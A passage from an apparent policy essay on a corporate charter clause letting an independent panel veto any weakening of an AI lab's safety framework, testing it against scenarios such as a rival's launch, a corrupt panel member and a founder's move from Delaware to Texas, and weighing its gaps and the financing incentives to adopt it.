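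The sixth item lets the lab try out stricter rules. Managers would hesitate to tighten the rules if every tightening became permanent. The lab could label every stricter rule temporary, but reversing them all would only return it to the framework it started with.

The eighth item resembles terms investors in private companies already obtain. One company's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* requires investors' consent to listed actions, even those carried out through a conversion or a move to another jurisdiction, and voids unapproved actions from the start. Another company's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* protects investors in the same way against mergers and harmful amendments. SpaceX's charter likewise voids any issue of new ten-vote shares to anyone other than Musk or his permitted transferees.

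The lab should also repeat the clause in a contract with its investors. A company that converts to another state's law generally keeps its existing contracts, so the promise could survive even if the new charter left it out.

### Testing the clause

In the first test, a rival has just launched a powerful model, and the lab wants to release its own in four days. The lab's model has crossed a danger threshold, and one of the safeguards the framework requires isn't ready, so the release would need a waiver. The panel has up to ten business days to decide. It could agree before the planned release, but a cautious panel might take all ten.

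The lab could meanwhile release a version with the dangerous abilities disabled, if the framework allowed it. It could also have asked the panel months earlier to approve a rule for cases like this, such as letting hospitals and power companies use the model first to fix weaknesses in their systems. The clause works fairly well here because it makes the lab plan for a rival's launch. The clause would do harm if criminals were already using the rival's model and the panel was slow to let defenders use a better one.

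In the second test, a panel member offers to support a waiver if the lab hires a friend's consulting firm. The lab can refuse, report the member to a court and seek votes from three of the other four members. Shareholders with the same veto could bargain for money much more openly, because they may vote in their own financial interest.

A subtler member would never mention the friend and would just keep asking for more tests until the lab understood what they wanted. The requirement to give reasons helps a little, because the evaluator could say whether the tests were useful. But a judge would be reluctant to overrule a plausible safety concern, so a patient and dishonest panel could still extract favors.

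In the third test, a founder with 60% of the votes asks the board to move the lab's incorporation from Delaware to Texas, under a new charter without a panel. Without the clause, the board's approval and the founder's votes would be enough, and after the TripAdvisor decision a court would probably not review the move for fairness. With the clause, the company must give the panel 30 days' notice and get consent from both the panel and the outside shareholders. The panel could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery for an injunction before the move took effect.

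The clause is weaker if the founder ignores the notice period and files the papers overnight. The move would be void under the old charter, but the panel might have to persuade a Texas court of that while managers ran the lab under the new charter. The contract with investors would then help, particularly if it let them sue in Delaware.

### What the clause would still miss

The clause protects the framework a lab already has, so it does little good if that framework is poor. It also can't prevent a dangerous release that the framework permits. Managers might design tests that fail to detect a model's worst abilities, or cut the safety team's computing power a little every month, without changing the policy. If a training run went wrong, someone would need the power to halt it the same day.

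Secrecy would remain a problem because the panel would see only the test results that the company gave it. A chief executive who certified a false file would take a legal risk, but if staff never ran the right test, there would be nothing to disclose. Letting safety staff contact the panel directly would help.

The clause also could not stop a founder from resigning and starting a new lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023, and no charter could have forced them to stay. The old company would legally keep the model weights, but people who had built one powerful model could probably build another.

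A delay of ten business days, usually 14 calendar days, would cost money. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $183 million a day. If the delayed model would have raised that by 5%, the company would lose about $130 million in revenue. The loss would be larger if customers moved permanently to a rival, and close to zero if the lab asked for consent while it was still testing the model.

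Some of the delays would be pointless. A lab that wanted to replace an outdated safeguard with a better one might have to wait for the panel, because removing a safeguard counts as weakening the framework. The panel could reduce these delays by approving routine replacements in advance.

### Why and when a controller might agree

Controllers gain nothing under corporate law by accepting this clause, so they would need some other reason. A founder who worries about future managers might want to bind them. The clause could also attract safety-minded staff, reassure governments and large customers, and help a cautious founder justify a delay to investors who want a faster release. But the founders most likely to agree are the cautious ones, who are least likely to need a veto.

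Money is a more dependable reason to accept the clause. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion wants to raise $10 billion. The new investors would receive 10/110 of the company, or 9.1%. If they valued the lab at only $90 billion without the clause, they would receive 10%. The extra 0.9% would cost the existing owners about $1 billion, so they should accept the clause if they expect it to cost them less than that. The new money from a financing round also makes a contractual promise enforceable in Delaware.

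Investors can also bargain over terms at a stock market listing, but this opportunity comes later and is usually weaker. Fund overseers complained about SpaceX's terms before its listing, according to Fortune, but Musk kept his control and the company still raised $75 billion. Investors who want a popular stock have little bargaining power unless they refuse the terms together. They have less after the listing, because amending the charter then requires the founder's votes. Anthropic and SpaceX have both passed this point, while OpenAI has not.

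A regulator can ask for a clause when a company needs the regulator's permission, much as the White House did at US Steel and two attorneys general did at OpenAI. A law covering every large lab would weaken the controller's main objection, that rivals not subject to a veto would move faster.

Outsiders can most easily obtain an approval right in an early financing round, before the founders have secured permanent control and while the lab still needs money. But few investors care about a safety framework at that stage, and the lab may not have written one yet. An investor could ask for the panel first and require the lab to submit a framework to it before training its first powerful model.
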